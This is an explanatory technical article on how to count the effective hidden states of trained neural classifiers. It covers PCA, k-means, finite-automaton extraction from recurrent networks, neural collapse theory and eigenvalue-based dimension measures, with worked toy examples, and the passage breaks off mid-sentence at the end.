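# Counting the effective states of a trained classifier: principal components, clusters and the elbow method

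## Hidden states, clusters and the two counts of states

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a string of symbols, to one of a fixed set of classes. To do this, it computes intermediate numbers, the activations of its hidden units. After training, the activation vectors for different inputs often gather into a few groups, and these groups often match the classes. The number of groups is a clue to what the network has learned, since a network that could produce billions of distinct activation patterns may use only a handful. Researchers usually look for the groups with two standard statistical tools, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, which are easy to run but also easy to misread.

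### One small classifier

A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer of a network for one input. For example, a network that sorts small images into three classes, A, B and C, might have one hidden layer of two units. For an input vector x, this layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and the max replaces any negative entry with zero. The pair of numbers h is the hidden state for that image. A layer of 500 units would map a thousand images to a thousand points in 500-dimensional space.

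Suppose that six images, two from each class, give these hidden states:

- class A: (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- class B: (5, 4) and (4, 5)
- class C: (9, 8) and (8, 9)

An output layer can determine the class from the sum s of the two activations. For example, if it scores A as 0, B as s − 5 and C as 2s − 18, and the highest score determines the class, the result is A at s = 1, B at s = 9 and C at s = 17.

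A network of this kind is feedforward, meaning that each input passes through the layers once. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its hidden state by the rule h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the symbol at step t. The hidden state here is the activation vector at one time step, and it holds everything the network retains of the sequence so far. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, argued that this vector encodes the association between an input and the prediction it calls for, rather than the input alone. That would explain why inputs with the same answer end up near each other.

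Three questions about a set of hidden states sound similar but have separate answers: how many directions the states vary in, how many groups they form, and whether the network's own dynamics pull states into those groups.

### Directions: principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original coordinates with uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). The first runs along the direction in which the data spread most, the next along the direction of greatest remaining spread, and so on.

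The calculation begins with centring. The mean of the six states is (4.5, 4.5), and subtracting it leaves (−3.5, −4.5), (−4.5, −3.5), (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5), (4.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 4.5). The covariance matrix C then collects the average products of these centred coordinates. Each unit has variance 65.5/6 ≈ 10.92, and the covariance between the two units is 62.5/6 ≈ 10.42. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which rescales every entry and leaves the shares of variance alone.)

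The principal directions are the eigenvectors of C, the unit vectors u for which Cu = λu, and each eigenvalue λ equals the variance along its direction. In this example, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 21.33 and the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, has eigenvalue 0.50. The total variance is 21.83, so the first direction accounts for 21.33/21.83, or 97.7 per cent, of it. The effective dimension, the number of directions that account for most of the variation, is therefore one, although the network distinguishes three classes.

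### Groups: k-means

The k-means algorithm looks for groups directly. The user chooses a number k, and the algorithm places k centres so as to make small the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre:

SSE = Σᵢ min_j ‖hᵢ − c_j‖²

where hᵢ is the i-th hidden state and c_j the j-th centre. It alternates two steps. With the centres fixed, it assigns every point to the nearest one; with the assignments fixed, it moves every centre to the mean of its points. Neither step can raise the SSE, and the algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change.

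The three centres start at (1, 0), (5, 4) and (9, 8). Each cluster contains the point at its centre and that point's neighbour, which gives an SSE of 6. The centres then move to (0.5, 0.5), (4.5, 4.5) and (8.5, 8.5), and the SSE falls to 3. The next assignment doesn't change the clusters, which match the three classes.

K-means can give a worse result from a different start. If the centres begin at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 4), all four points of classes B and C go to the third centre, which moves to (6.5, 6.5), and the algorithm stops with an SSE of 34. This result is a local optimum that splits class A in two and merges B with C. Another round of reassignment would not change it, because each point is already nearest its own centre. The point (5, 4), for example, lies at squared distance 8.5 from its centre and 32 from the nearest alternative. Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006), in *k-means++*,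 note that plain k-means has no guarantee of accuracy and propose choosing the starting centres more carefully. Their method draws each new centre at random from the data, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If the first centre is (1, 0), its neighbour (0, 1) becomes the next with probability 2/326, about 0.6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a uniform draw from the remaining points. On average, the resulting SSE is within a factor of order log k of the best possible one. Analysts also commonly run the algorithm from several starts and keep the result with the lowest SSE.

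None of this checks whether k was a sensible choice. Ask for three clusters in a shapeless cloud and k-means will return three.

### Why a count of dimensions is not a count of groups

One firm link between directions and groups is that K points, once their mean is subtracted, span at most K − 1 dimensions. The centred vectors sum to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others, and at most K − 1 can be independent. Two points therefore lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and ten groups of hidden states, if tight enough to treat as points, lie in at most nine dimensions.

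Three class means at the corners of an equilateral triangle span two dimensions, the most that three points can, and PCA gives two equal eigenvalues. The class means in the toy network lie on a line, so they span only one. Ten groups could span anywhere from one dimension to nine. An analyst who finds that two components carry nearly all the variance can therefore conclude that there are at least three distinct points, but cannot put an upper limit on their number.

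Scatter within the groups makes even the lower limit less reliable. The six toy states span two dimensions, although their class means span only one, because the two members of each class differ slightly. In an extreme case, a round cloud in 50 dimensions has 50 equal eigenvalues but forms only one group.

### Groups without dynamics

Tight clusters also don't show whether the states are attractors. An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a system's own dynamics return it after a small disturbance. Suppose a single recurrent unit stores one of two values, one positive and one negative, while no input arrives. If its update rule is h_t = h_{t−1}, a state that noise moves from 1 to 0.8 stays at 0.8. If the rule is h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the stored values are about 0.958 and −0.958, and a state at 0.8 moves to 0.922, 0.951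 and 0.956 over the next three steps. Recordings of either unit, undisturbed, would show two tight clusters, although only the tanh unit has attractors.

In a feedforward classifier, a layer's output never returns to that layer, so the question does not arise in this form. The classifier's clusters may still be very tight, because late training can shrink the states of each class towards their mean. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.

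Recurrent networks can also move nearby states apart instead of settling. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen ran a network of three recurrent units from a thousand starting states, all inside a ball of radius 0.01. Any clustering method would put these states in one group. Yet with no difference in input, the points straddled the boundary between the network's two outputs by the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region the network visits.

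### What the architecture can hold and what the task lists

Saying that a network uses few states requires a number to compare with, called the nominal state count. This term has two senses, which give enormously different numbers.

One count is the capacity of the architecture. A layer of n units that are each either on or off can hold 2ⁿ patterns, which for 15 units is 32,768. If each unit can take four values, the count becomes 4¹⁵, or more than a billion. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used this figure to illustrate how many states a small hidden layer can hold. Real activations vary continuously, so the count depends on the resolution the analyst picks and is more a convention than a property of the network.

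The other sense is the number of states in a description of the task. For an image classifier, these states may just be the classes. For a task on sequences, the usual description is a deterministic finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, a transition function that gives the next state for every state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The machine accepts a string if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state.

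One example is the parity task, which is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. An automaton needs two states for this, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, stays in its current state when it reads a 0, and switches states when it reads a 1. Odd is the accepting state. On the string 1011, the automaton goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it accepts.

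Kolen gives the standard definition from automata theory, in which two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Two states can agree on the next output and still be different. In a small grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber used in experiments on learning, the letters X and S may follow either node 1 or node 3, but an X leads to a different place from each. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that networks with three hidden units occasionally gave these two nodes almost identical hidden states, and those networks then failed to distinguish the first X in a string from the second.

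The effective state count is the number of distinct groups of hidden states that a network occupies. Two groups are distinct if they lead to different outputs or, on the same next symbol, to different groups. For example, suppose a network with three on/off units solves parity by counting ones modulo 4. The units can form eight patterns and parity requires only two states, but the network occupies four groups, one for each remainder. Remainders 0 and 2 always lead to the same outputs, but they count separately because a 1 sends them to different groups.

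In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent layer of 100 units on the parity of all binary strings up to length ten. If each unit were only on or off, the layer could hold 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. They counted two hidden states as one when the distance between them fell below a small threshold, and followed the network's transitions to build an automaton. It had a finite number of states, but far more than two. A standard algorithm that merges states giving the same outputs for any further input then reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

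### Where the method came from

Researchers have extracted automata from hidden states since the late 1980s. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained a recurrent network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from Reber's grammar. After training on 60,000 strings, the network was tested on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3 per cent were grammatical. It accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected the rest. They then recorded the hidden states and applied hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar vectors first. The states formed groups that matched the nodes of the grammar, whatever letter the network had just read.

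The match between clusters and grammar nodes depended on the size of the network. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues reported in 1991 that when they gave the network 15 hidden units, only nodes 4 and 5 kept a single cluster each. The states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split according to the preceding step through the grammar, which did not affect the prediction. The larger network still recognised the strings perfectly. The clean match they found in 1989 was therefore partly a result of having few hidden units, and they themselves called it the exception rather than the rule.

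Others turned the observation into procedures for extracting an automaton from a trained network. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated one in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues cut each unit's range from 0 to 1 into q equal parts, which divides the space of N units into qᴺ boxes. They treated every box that the network entered as a state, recorded which box each symbol led to, and merged the redundant states. The network usually entered far fewer than qᴺ boxes. In one trial, a program generated a random ten-state grammar without showing it to the researchers. With ten hidden units and q = 2, there were 1,024 possible boxes, but the merged automaton had ten states and was correct. It outperformed the networks, which usually misclassified less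 than 1 per cent of the 65,535 test strings. Most other choices of q gave different automata, usually with more than a hundred states after merging, so Giles and colleagues chose the small automaton that recurred most often across runs.

The number of equal boxes also grows exponentially with the number of units. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), k-means and other clustering methods eased this problem during the 1990s. In *Self-clustering recurrent networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) found that trained networks tended to form discrete clusters without help, but that the states gradually drifted out of their clusters on long strings. To fix this, they rounded the hidden state to discrete values before feeding it back.

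Kolen objected to this whole line of work because a researcher who divides a continuous space into regions will always obtain some discrete description, whether or not the network computes with discrete states. In 1996, *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* offered a theoretical answer by proving that a recurrent network which performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the smallest automaton for that computation. The theorem supports extraction when a network performs such a computation, but Kolen doubted whether a given network does, and clustering alone cannot settle that question.

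*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) gives the name "clustering hypothesis" to the assumption behind these methods, that a network that has learned such a task tends to divide its hidden space into well-formed regions that map onto the smallest automaton. The 15-unit network of 1991 contradicts a strict one-to-one reading of this hypothesis, and current practice allows for some mismatch. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which extracts machines that turn one string into another, rescales the activations, runs k-means and takes the clusters as states. If hidden states in the same cluster respond to the same symbol with different outputs or different next states, the method tries to split the cluster.

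## Why training gathers hidden states by class

The last hidden layer of a well-trained image classifier has a roughly predictable structure. If the task has K classes with equal numbers of training examples, and training runs for long enough, the hidden states for the training images form K tight groups, one per class, and the group means lie as far apart as equal spacing allows. This pattern is called neural collapse. Simplified models explain much of it and show where it breaks down. The exceptions matter for counting states because some reduce the number of groups, while others reduce only the number of directions.

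### Four properties of the last layer

Let h_ik be the hidden state for the i-th training input of class k, μ_k the mean of that class, and μ the mean of all the states. Two covariance matrices separate the variation inside classes from the variation between them:

Σ_W = average over i and k of (h_ik − μ_k)(h_ik − μ_k)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over k of (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

With classes of equal size, the two add up to the covariance matrix that PCA uses. The output layer gives class k the score w_k·h + b_k. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described four tendencies that appear together late in training:

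- Variation within classes vanishes relative to variation between them: tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K → 0. Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others.
- The class means form a regular simplex: the lengths ‖μ_k − μ‖ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two centred means tends to −1/(K−1).
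- The classifier weights align with the class means: W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where the rows of W are the w_k, the rows of M are the centred means μ_k − μ, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
- The decisions become nearest-mean decisions: the class with the highest w_k·h + b_k is the class with the smallest ‖h − μ_k‖.

These properties are connected. Papyan and colleagues proved, for two standard ways of fitting the output layer, that tight classes and a simplex of means together imply aligned weights and nearest-mean decisions. The last step is short. Once the weights align and the offsets b_k cancel the global mean, the scores rank the classes by (μ_k − μ)·(h − μ). The squared distance to a class mean expands to

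‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2(μ_k − μ)·(h − μ) + ‖μ_k − μ‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the last term is too when the class means form a simplex. The class with the nearest mean therefore has the highest score.

### Evidence from 480 networks

Papyan and colleagues drew their 2020 evidence from three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the thousand categories of ImageNet. They gave every class in a dataset the same number of images. They trained each network with 25 learning rates on each of the six smaller datasets and with ten on ImageNet, for a total of 480 trained networks. For each of the 21 pairs of network and dataset, they kept the trained network with the lowest final test error.

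The length of training was the important part of the design. Training ran for 350 passes through the data, or 300 for ImageNet, and continued long after the networks classified 99.9 per cent of the training images correctly (99.6 per cent for ImageNet). The threshold was below 100 per cent because some of the labels are wrong. The cross-entropy loss is still positive at that point, so the weights keep changing. All the measures of collapse fell as training went on, and the scatter within classes kept shrinking well into this late phase. A classifier that stopped training earlier may show only part of the pattern. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse needs prolonged training beyond zero error, but the trend towards it is visible before then.

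Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases between the first pass with zero training error and the last pass, and the median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet. The largest drop was from 65.04 to 62.38 per cent. Collapse and accuracy both changed over time, so their coincidence does not show that one caused the other.

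### The angle between class means

The value −1/(K−1) follows from symmetry. Let u_1, …, u_K be the centred class means, rescaled to length one. If the centred means all have the same length, the u_k sum to zero, just as the centred means do. Suppose that every pair has the same cosine c. Then

0 = ‖u_1 + … + u_K‖² = K + K(K−1)c

because the expansion contains K squares equal to 1 and K(K−1) cross terms equal to c. Hence c = −1/(K−1). The same expansion shows that no wider equal angle is possible: a squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine among any K unit vectors is at least −1/(K−1).

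For K = 3 the cosine is −1/2, the angle is 120 degrees, and the means are the corners of an equilateral triangle. For K = 10 the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is 96.4 degrees. With a thousand classes the angle is 90.06 degrees, too close to a right angle to tell apart by measuring a real network. Means at distance R from the global mean are R√(2K/(K−1)) apart, which is 1.73R for three classes and 1.49R for ten.

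Centring is essential here because many networks, including the toy classifier, replace negative activations with zero, and two vectors without negative entries never have a cosine below zero. For example, three class means at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a regular simplex, but their raw cosines are all 0. Subtracting the global mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) turns the first two into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). Their dot product is −1/3 and their squared lengths are both 2/3, so their cosine is −1/2.

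When the means of K classes form a regular simplex and the scatter within classes is negligible, PCA gives K − 1 equal eigenvalues and the rest are close to zero. A ten-class network at full collapse therefore has nine principal components, each with 11.1 per cent of the variance.

### Why cross-entropy and weight decay favour a simplex

Nothing in the training procedure mentions angles or simplexes. The standard explanation starts from the unconstrained-features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed. A large network can produce almost any set of last-layer states for its training data, so the model ignores the earlier layers and treats the states themselves as free variables. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed the version closest to ordinary practice,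 in which training minimises

average of CE(W h_ik + b, k) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

H is the matrix of all states, and CE is the cross-entropy loss, −log(e^{z_k}/Σ_j e^{z_j}) for scores z and correct class k. The other terms are weight decay, which penalizes squared size. In practice, weight decay applies to the weights of every layer rather than to the states, but small weights in the earlier layers also keep the states small.

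The model has no inputs that could keep states of the same class apart. With W and b fixed, every state of class k minimises the same function of h, the cross-entropy for class k plus a multiple of ‖h‖². This function is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, and all the states of the class end up there.

The simplex comes from a trade-off between the loss and the penalty. Adding the same vector to every w_k raises all the scores for an input equally, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Weight decay therefore removes any shared component, and the weight vectors sum to zero. Suppose there are three classes, each state is parallel to the weight vector of its class, and the product of their lengths is 4. If the three weight vectors were at right angles, the correct score would be 4, the other two 0, and the loss log(1 + 2e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.036. In a simplex, the wrong scores drop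 to −2 and the loss to log(1 + 2e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.005. The lengths, and so the penalties, are the same in both cases. The advantage shrinks as K grows, because the gap between the right and wrong scores is only K/(K−1) times the gap in the right-angled arrangement. States align with the weight vectors of their classes for a similar reason, since for given lengths w_k·h is largest when the two vectors point the same way.

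Zhu and colleagues proved that every global minimum of this objective has the collapsed form if the classes are balanced and the layer has at least K units, one more than the simplex itself needs. With more than K units, the loss curves downwards in some direction at every other stationary point, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not settle at one. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 collapsed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under three optimisation algorithms, and they concluded that collapse does not depend on the algorithm. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that it does.

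A proof about minima also gives little information about the path training takes. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gave the first proof that gradient descent on cross-entropy, with infinitely small steps, reaches the collapsed arrangement in this model. The proof needs balanced classes, no weight decay, a special starting point and a number of classes that is a power of two. Even then, convergence slows down exponentially and training can stay near other arrangements for a long time. With eight or more classes, some runs first move away from the simplex. Ordinary small random starts mostly avoid this.

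One objection to this argument is that the hidden states of a real network cannot be chosen freely. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) answered it for one kind of network in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*. They proved that collapse occurs when the whole network is trained, from inputs to outputs, if it has a wide first layer and ends in at least two linear layers.

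### Deep models can do better with fewer directions

The unconstrained-features model places a single weight matrix after the free states. Adding more layers changes the result, because weight decay on a chain of matrices penalises the number of directions that the chain transmits. For a product of L matrices, the smallest possible total penalty is proportional to Σ s_i^{2/L}, where the singular values s_i are the strengths of the product along its independent directions. With L = 2, this sum is 8 for either two directions of strength 4 or one direction of strength 8. With L = 10, it is 2 × 4^{0.2} ≈ 2.64 for the two directions and 8^{0.2} ≈ 1.52 for the single one. In a long chain, every transmitted direction adds nearly the same penalty regardless of its strength, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of directions.

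A regular simplex uses as many directions as K class means can span, which raises the training objective. For networks trained with squared loss, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, constructed an arrangement that uses fewer directions. It achieves a lower objective than full collapse with three layers and at least ten classes, or with four or more layers and at least six classes. In the ten-class case, each class is assigned a different one of the ten possible pairs of five coordinates. Its mean has the same positive value in those two coordinates and zero in the other three. Two classes that share a coordinate have a cosine of 1/2, and two that don't have a cosine of 0, so the angles are no longer equal. The final nonlinear layer then turns these five dimensions back into ten, which allows the output layer to separate the classes. Full collapse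 in their model, which has no offsets, needs ten dimensions throughout. PCA centres the data, which reduces the five dimensions to four and the ten to nine.

Gradient descent finds solutions of this kind in practice. Súkeník and colleagues attached a five-layer head to a ResNet-20 and trained the whole network with standard weight decay. In the middle of the head, the ten class means spanned eight or nine dimensions on CIFAR-10 and five to seven on MNIST. The effect may be weak at ordinary settings, because they had to raise weight decay to 0.08 for CIFAR-10, while Papyan's team used 0.0005 for the same dataset. In every experiment, the states of each class still shrank to their mean, so there were still ten groups even though the number of dimensions fell. The 2024 proof shows that this shrinkage remains optimal in the last layer.

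Cross-entropy gives the same result. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, proved that full collapse is not the best solution in a deep linear version of the model with three or more layers and at least four classes. One better arrangement puts each pair of classes at opposite ends of its own axis, so ten classes need five directions. With enough layers, even two directions can be better than full collapse. Ten unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle are 36 degrees apart, and each has a dot product of 1 with itself and at most cos 36° ≈ 0.81 with any other, so the correct class always gets the highest score. The margin is only 0.19, compared with 1.11 for a simplex of the same size, so the network needs larger weights to compensate. In a deep enough network, these larger weights still add less to the weight penalty than the seven extra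 directions a simplex needs.

Two findings by Garrod and Keating may explain why researchers see full collapse so often. They showed that with weak weight decay, full collapse remains a stationary point with no downward curvature, so gradient descent does not easily escape it. As the network gets wider, the set of weights that produce full collapse also grows in dimension faster than the sets that produce the alternatives. They offer this as a heuristic explanation, and it agrees with their simulations, in which full collapse became more likely with greater width and weaker decay.

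*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions for these now-standard architectures are approximately collapsed, including the simplex arrangement, and that the approximation improves with depth. The same researchers' 2024 construction led to a different conclusion, but the two results are compatible because they concern different penalties. In a ResNet or transformer, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and layer normalisation fixes the length of every state. As the number of blocks grows, the problem approaches one in which only the last weight matrix is penalised, so extra directions no longer add to the penalty at many successive layers. The theorem again describes the best solution, which may not be the one that training finds, but deeper networks did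 collapse more in the paper's experiments. An analyst therefore has more reason to expect K − 1 equal directions in a deep residual network than in a stack of plain layers with strong weight decay.

### Unequal classes, too many classes and earlier layers

Most of these theorems assume balanced classes, and imbalance changes the class means. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) reviews two such effects from earlier work. The means of rare classes can merge, which researchers call minority collapse, and in deep linear networks the best solution has means that scale with class size. Merging lowers the effective state count. If four rare classes out of ten shared one mean, the layer would contain seven groups, and the network could not tell those four classes apart. Fixing the output weights as a simplex before training can avoid this and produce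 neural collapse even on unbalanced data.

Class imbalance can also distort the measurement even when the class means are regular. Suppose three class means u_1, u_2 and u_3 form a simplex of unit vectors, but 80 per cent of the examples belong to class 1 and 10 per cent to each of the others. The mean of all the states is then 0.8u_1 + 0.1u_2 + 0.1u_3, which equals 0.7u_1 because the three vectors sum to zero. After this mean is subtracted, the cosine between the means of the two rare classes is 0.69/2.19 ≈ 0.32 instead of −0.5, so the classes appear to have begun merging. Subtracting the unweighted average of the three class means avoids this.

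A simplex is also impossible when the number of classes exceeds the number of units by more than one. Image classifiers rarely come near this limit. ResNets typically have 512 units in the last hidden layer for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 2,048 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Recommendation and document-retrieval systems can have far more classes than units, and there the class means must form another arrangement. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, cites recent work on layers of d units with between d + 2 and 2d classes. This range is named after the orthoplex, the shape whose corners are the two ends of each axis. Four classes in two dimensions, for example, can sit at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Some pairs are then opposite and others at right angles, so the cosine is not the same for every pair.

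Hidden states collapse less in earlier layers. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites findings of a weaker form of the pattern in intermediate layers, and Zhu and colleagues say the clusters tighten progressively from layer to layer. The same network can therefore have ten clear clusters in its last hidden layer but no clear clusters halfway through, so any count of states needs to come with the layer it was taken from.

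### One small ratio does not establish the pattern

Many studies summarise collapse in a single number, often the ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B). Alqithami points out that such a ratio measures how compact the classes are but cannot be used to check the angles, the alignment of the weights or the nearest-mean decisions. The toy classifier with classes A, B and C shows that some of these properties can hold without the others.

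Each of the six states lies at squared distance 0.5 from its class mean, so tr(Σ_W) = 0.5. After centring, the class means are (−4, −4), (0, 0) and (4, 4), so tr(Σ_B) = (32 + 0 + 32)/3 ≈ 21.33. The ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) is about 0.023. The measure with the pseudoinverse is exactly zero, because the pseudoinverse gives zero weight to scatter in directions that do not separate the means. Here the scatter inside every class runs along (1, −1), while the means differ only along (1, 1).

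The decisions also pass their test, because the nearest mean changes at activation sums of 5 and 13, exactly where the output scores tie. The weight vectors are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Subtracting (1, 1) from all three changes no decision and makes them equal to the centred means divided by four, so the weights are aligned with the means too. But the centred means lie on a line and one of them has length zero, so they are far from forming a simplex. Checking for a simplex requires the lengths of the centred means and the cosines between them. The low-rank solutions of deep networks would fail that check in the same way.

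### Collapse and generalisation are separate questions

All four properties describe the training data, though Papyan and colleagues also checked the nearest-mean rule on test images. In the unconstrained-features model, states exist only for training examples, so the theory makes no prediction about new inputs. Han and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a network could map its training set onto a perfect simplex and still send test inputs to the wrong class means.

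Zhu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which leave nothing to generalise, and sufficiently wide networks still memorised the labels and collapsed. With the true labels, their three optimisation algorithms all produced collapse but notably different test accuracies. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse occurs reliably on training data but not on test data, and that stronger collapse in training can go with worse test performance. According to Alqithami's summary, Hong and Ling (2024) found in *Beyond Unconstrained Features* that shallow networks can collapse and still generalise poorly when the signal in the data is weak compared with the noise.

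Networks can also generalise well without collapse. Han and colleagues added a term to the training loss that prevented tight classes, and their networks generalised as well as before. They also trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The scatter within classes began to fall relative to the distances between them while the network was still memorising, so the tightening at that stage did not show whether the network could solve new examples.

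Preventing collapse does not necessarily dissolve the groups either. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without a similar term. They tracked how well the other members of a point's class represent it, compared with the dataset as a whole, and found nearly identical curves with and without the term throughout training. They measured output scores rather than hidden states, so the results are only indirect evidence about clusters in the last hidden layer. But they suggest that a network can keep its classes apart without shrinking each one to a point. The number of groups may then match the number of classes even though every measure of collapse is poor.

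## Measuring dimension with principal component analysis

At full neural collapse, PCA on ten classes gives nine equal eigenvalues followed by zeros, so the dimension is clearly nine. Hidden states from real networks usually also have a long tail of small eigenvalues. The reported dimension then depends on how the analyst collected the states and on the rule for turning the eigenvalues into one number. Either choice can change the result severalfold.

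### Collecting the states

The first step is to choose a layer. Questions about the classification decision usually call for the last hidden layer, because the output layer takes it as input directly. Convolutional image networks have a separate vector for every position in the image until a pooling step averages them. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) took the states just after this step, so each image gave one vector.

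A sequence gives one state per time step, so the analyst must also choose whether to use only the last step or pool many steps. States from the last step show what separates the final answers, while pooled states also include variation from earlier steps. Suppose a recurrent network stores its answer as +1 or −1 along one direction from the first symbol on, and counts the steps from 1 to 10 along another. At the last step the counter is always 10, so all the variance lies along the answer direction. Over all ten steps, the counter has variance 8.25 and the answer has variance 1, so the first principal component is the counter, with 89 per cent of the total variance.

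Long sequences also contribute more states to a pool than short ones. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* simulated a network of 256 recurrent units and pooled states from only the last 200 milliseconds of each stimulus, over about 5,000 trials per task. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) studied sentences of different lengths in the language model Llama 3 and kept only the state at each sentence's last token (unit of text).

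The inputs should be ones the network did not see in training, because training states often cluster more tightly than new ones, which can make the dimension look too low. Each class should supply the same number of inputs, because PCA weights a class mean by how often the class occurs. In the earlier example of a three-class simplex, with 80 per cent of the inputs in one class and 10 per cent in each of the others, the two components hold 71 and 29 per cent of the variance instead of half each.

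The next step is centring, without which the mean state counts as variation. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* omits centring to preserve the position of the origin in its plots, which suits a picture better than a count of dimensions. Chun and colleagues distinguish centring each unit over inputs from centring each input over units. The two generally give different dimensions, and only the first measures how the states vary from one input to another.

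Standardising goes further and divides each unit's activation by its standard deviation. A unit that barely responds to any input then has the same variance as the most active one, which can turn a spectrum with one large eigenvalue into a nearly flat one. Within one layer, it is sensible to leave activations unstandardised by default, because the output layer receives them at their original scale. Standardising makes more sense when the data combine layers with very different scales, or when a few units with huge activations hide the rest.

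The analyst then computes the eigenvalues and repeats the procedure for several networks trained from different random seeds. The eigenvalues can be compared across seeds, but not the principal directions, because unit 12 in one network does not correspond to unit 12 in another.

### From a spectrum to a number

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the eigenvalues and p_i = λ_i/Σ_j λ_j the share of variance along each direction. Four common measures use only these numbers:

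- The 95 per cent threshold is the smallest m for which p₁ + … + p_m ≥ 0.95.
- The participation ratio is (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which equals 1/Σp_i².
- The effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), the exponential of the spectrum's entropy.
- The numerical rank is the number of eigenvalues with λ_i ≥ τλ₁, for a small cut-off τ.

Thresholds vary widely. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* lists 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent as typical. For numerical rank, Chou and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.001.

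If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio, effective rank and numerical rank all equal m. They differ when there are also many small, nonzero eigenvalues. The participation ratio squares each eigenvalue's share of the variance, which makes it less sensitive to small eigenvalues, so it never exceeds the effective rank. The two are often close, but Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured an effective rank of 79.0 and a participation ratio of 30.3 in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of waste. In brain recordings, *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* found that the participation ratio tracks the number of components needed to explain 70 per cent of the variance, a much looser standard than 95 per cent.

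A different family of methods estimates intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to move around locally within the set of states. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, although PCA needs two directions for it. The TwoNN method uses each point's distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points spread evenly over a small region of dimension D, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds x is x^(−D), which leads to the estimate

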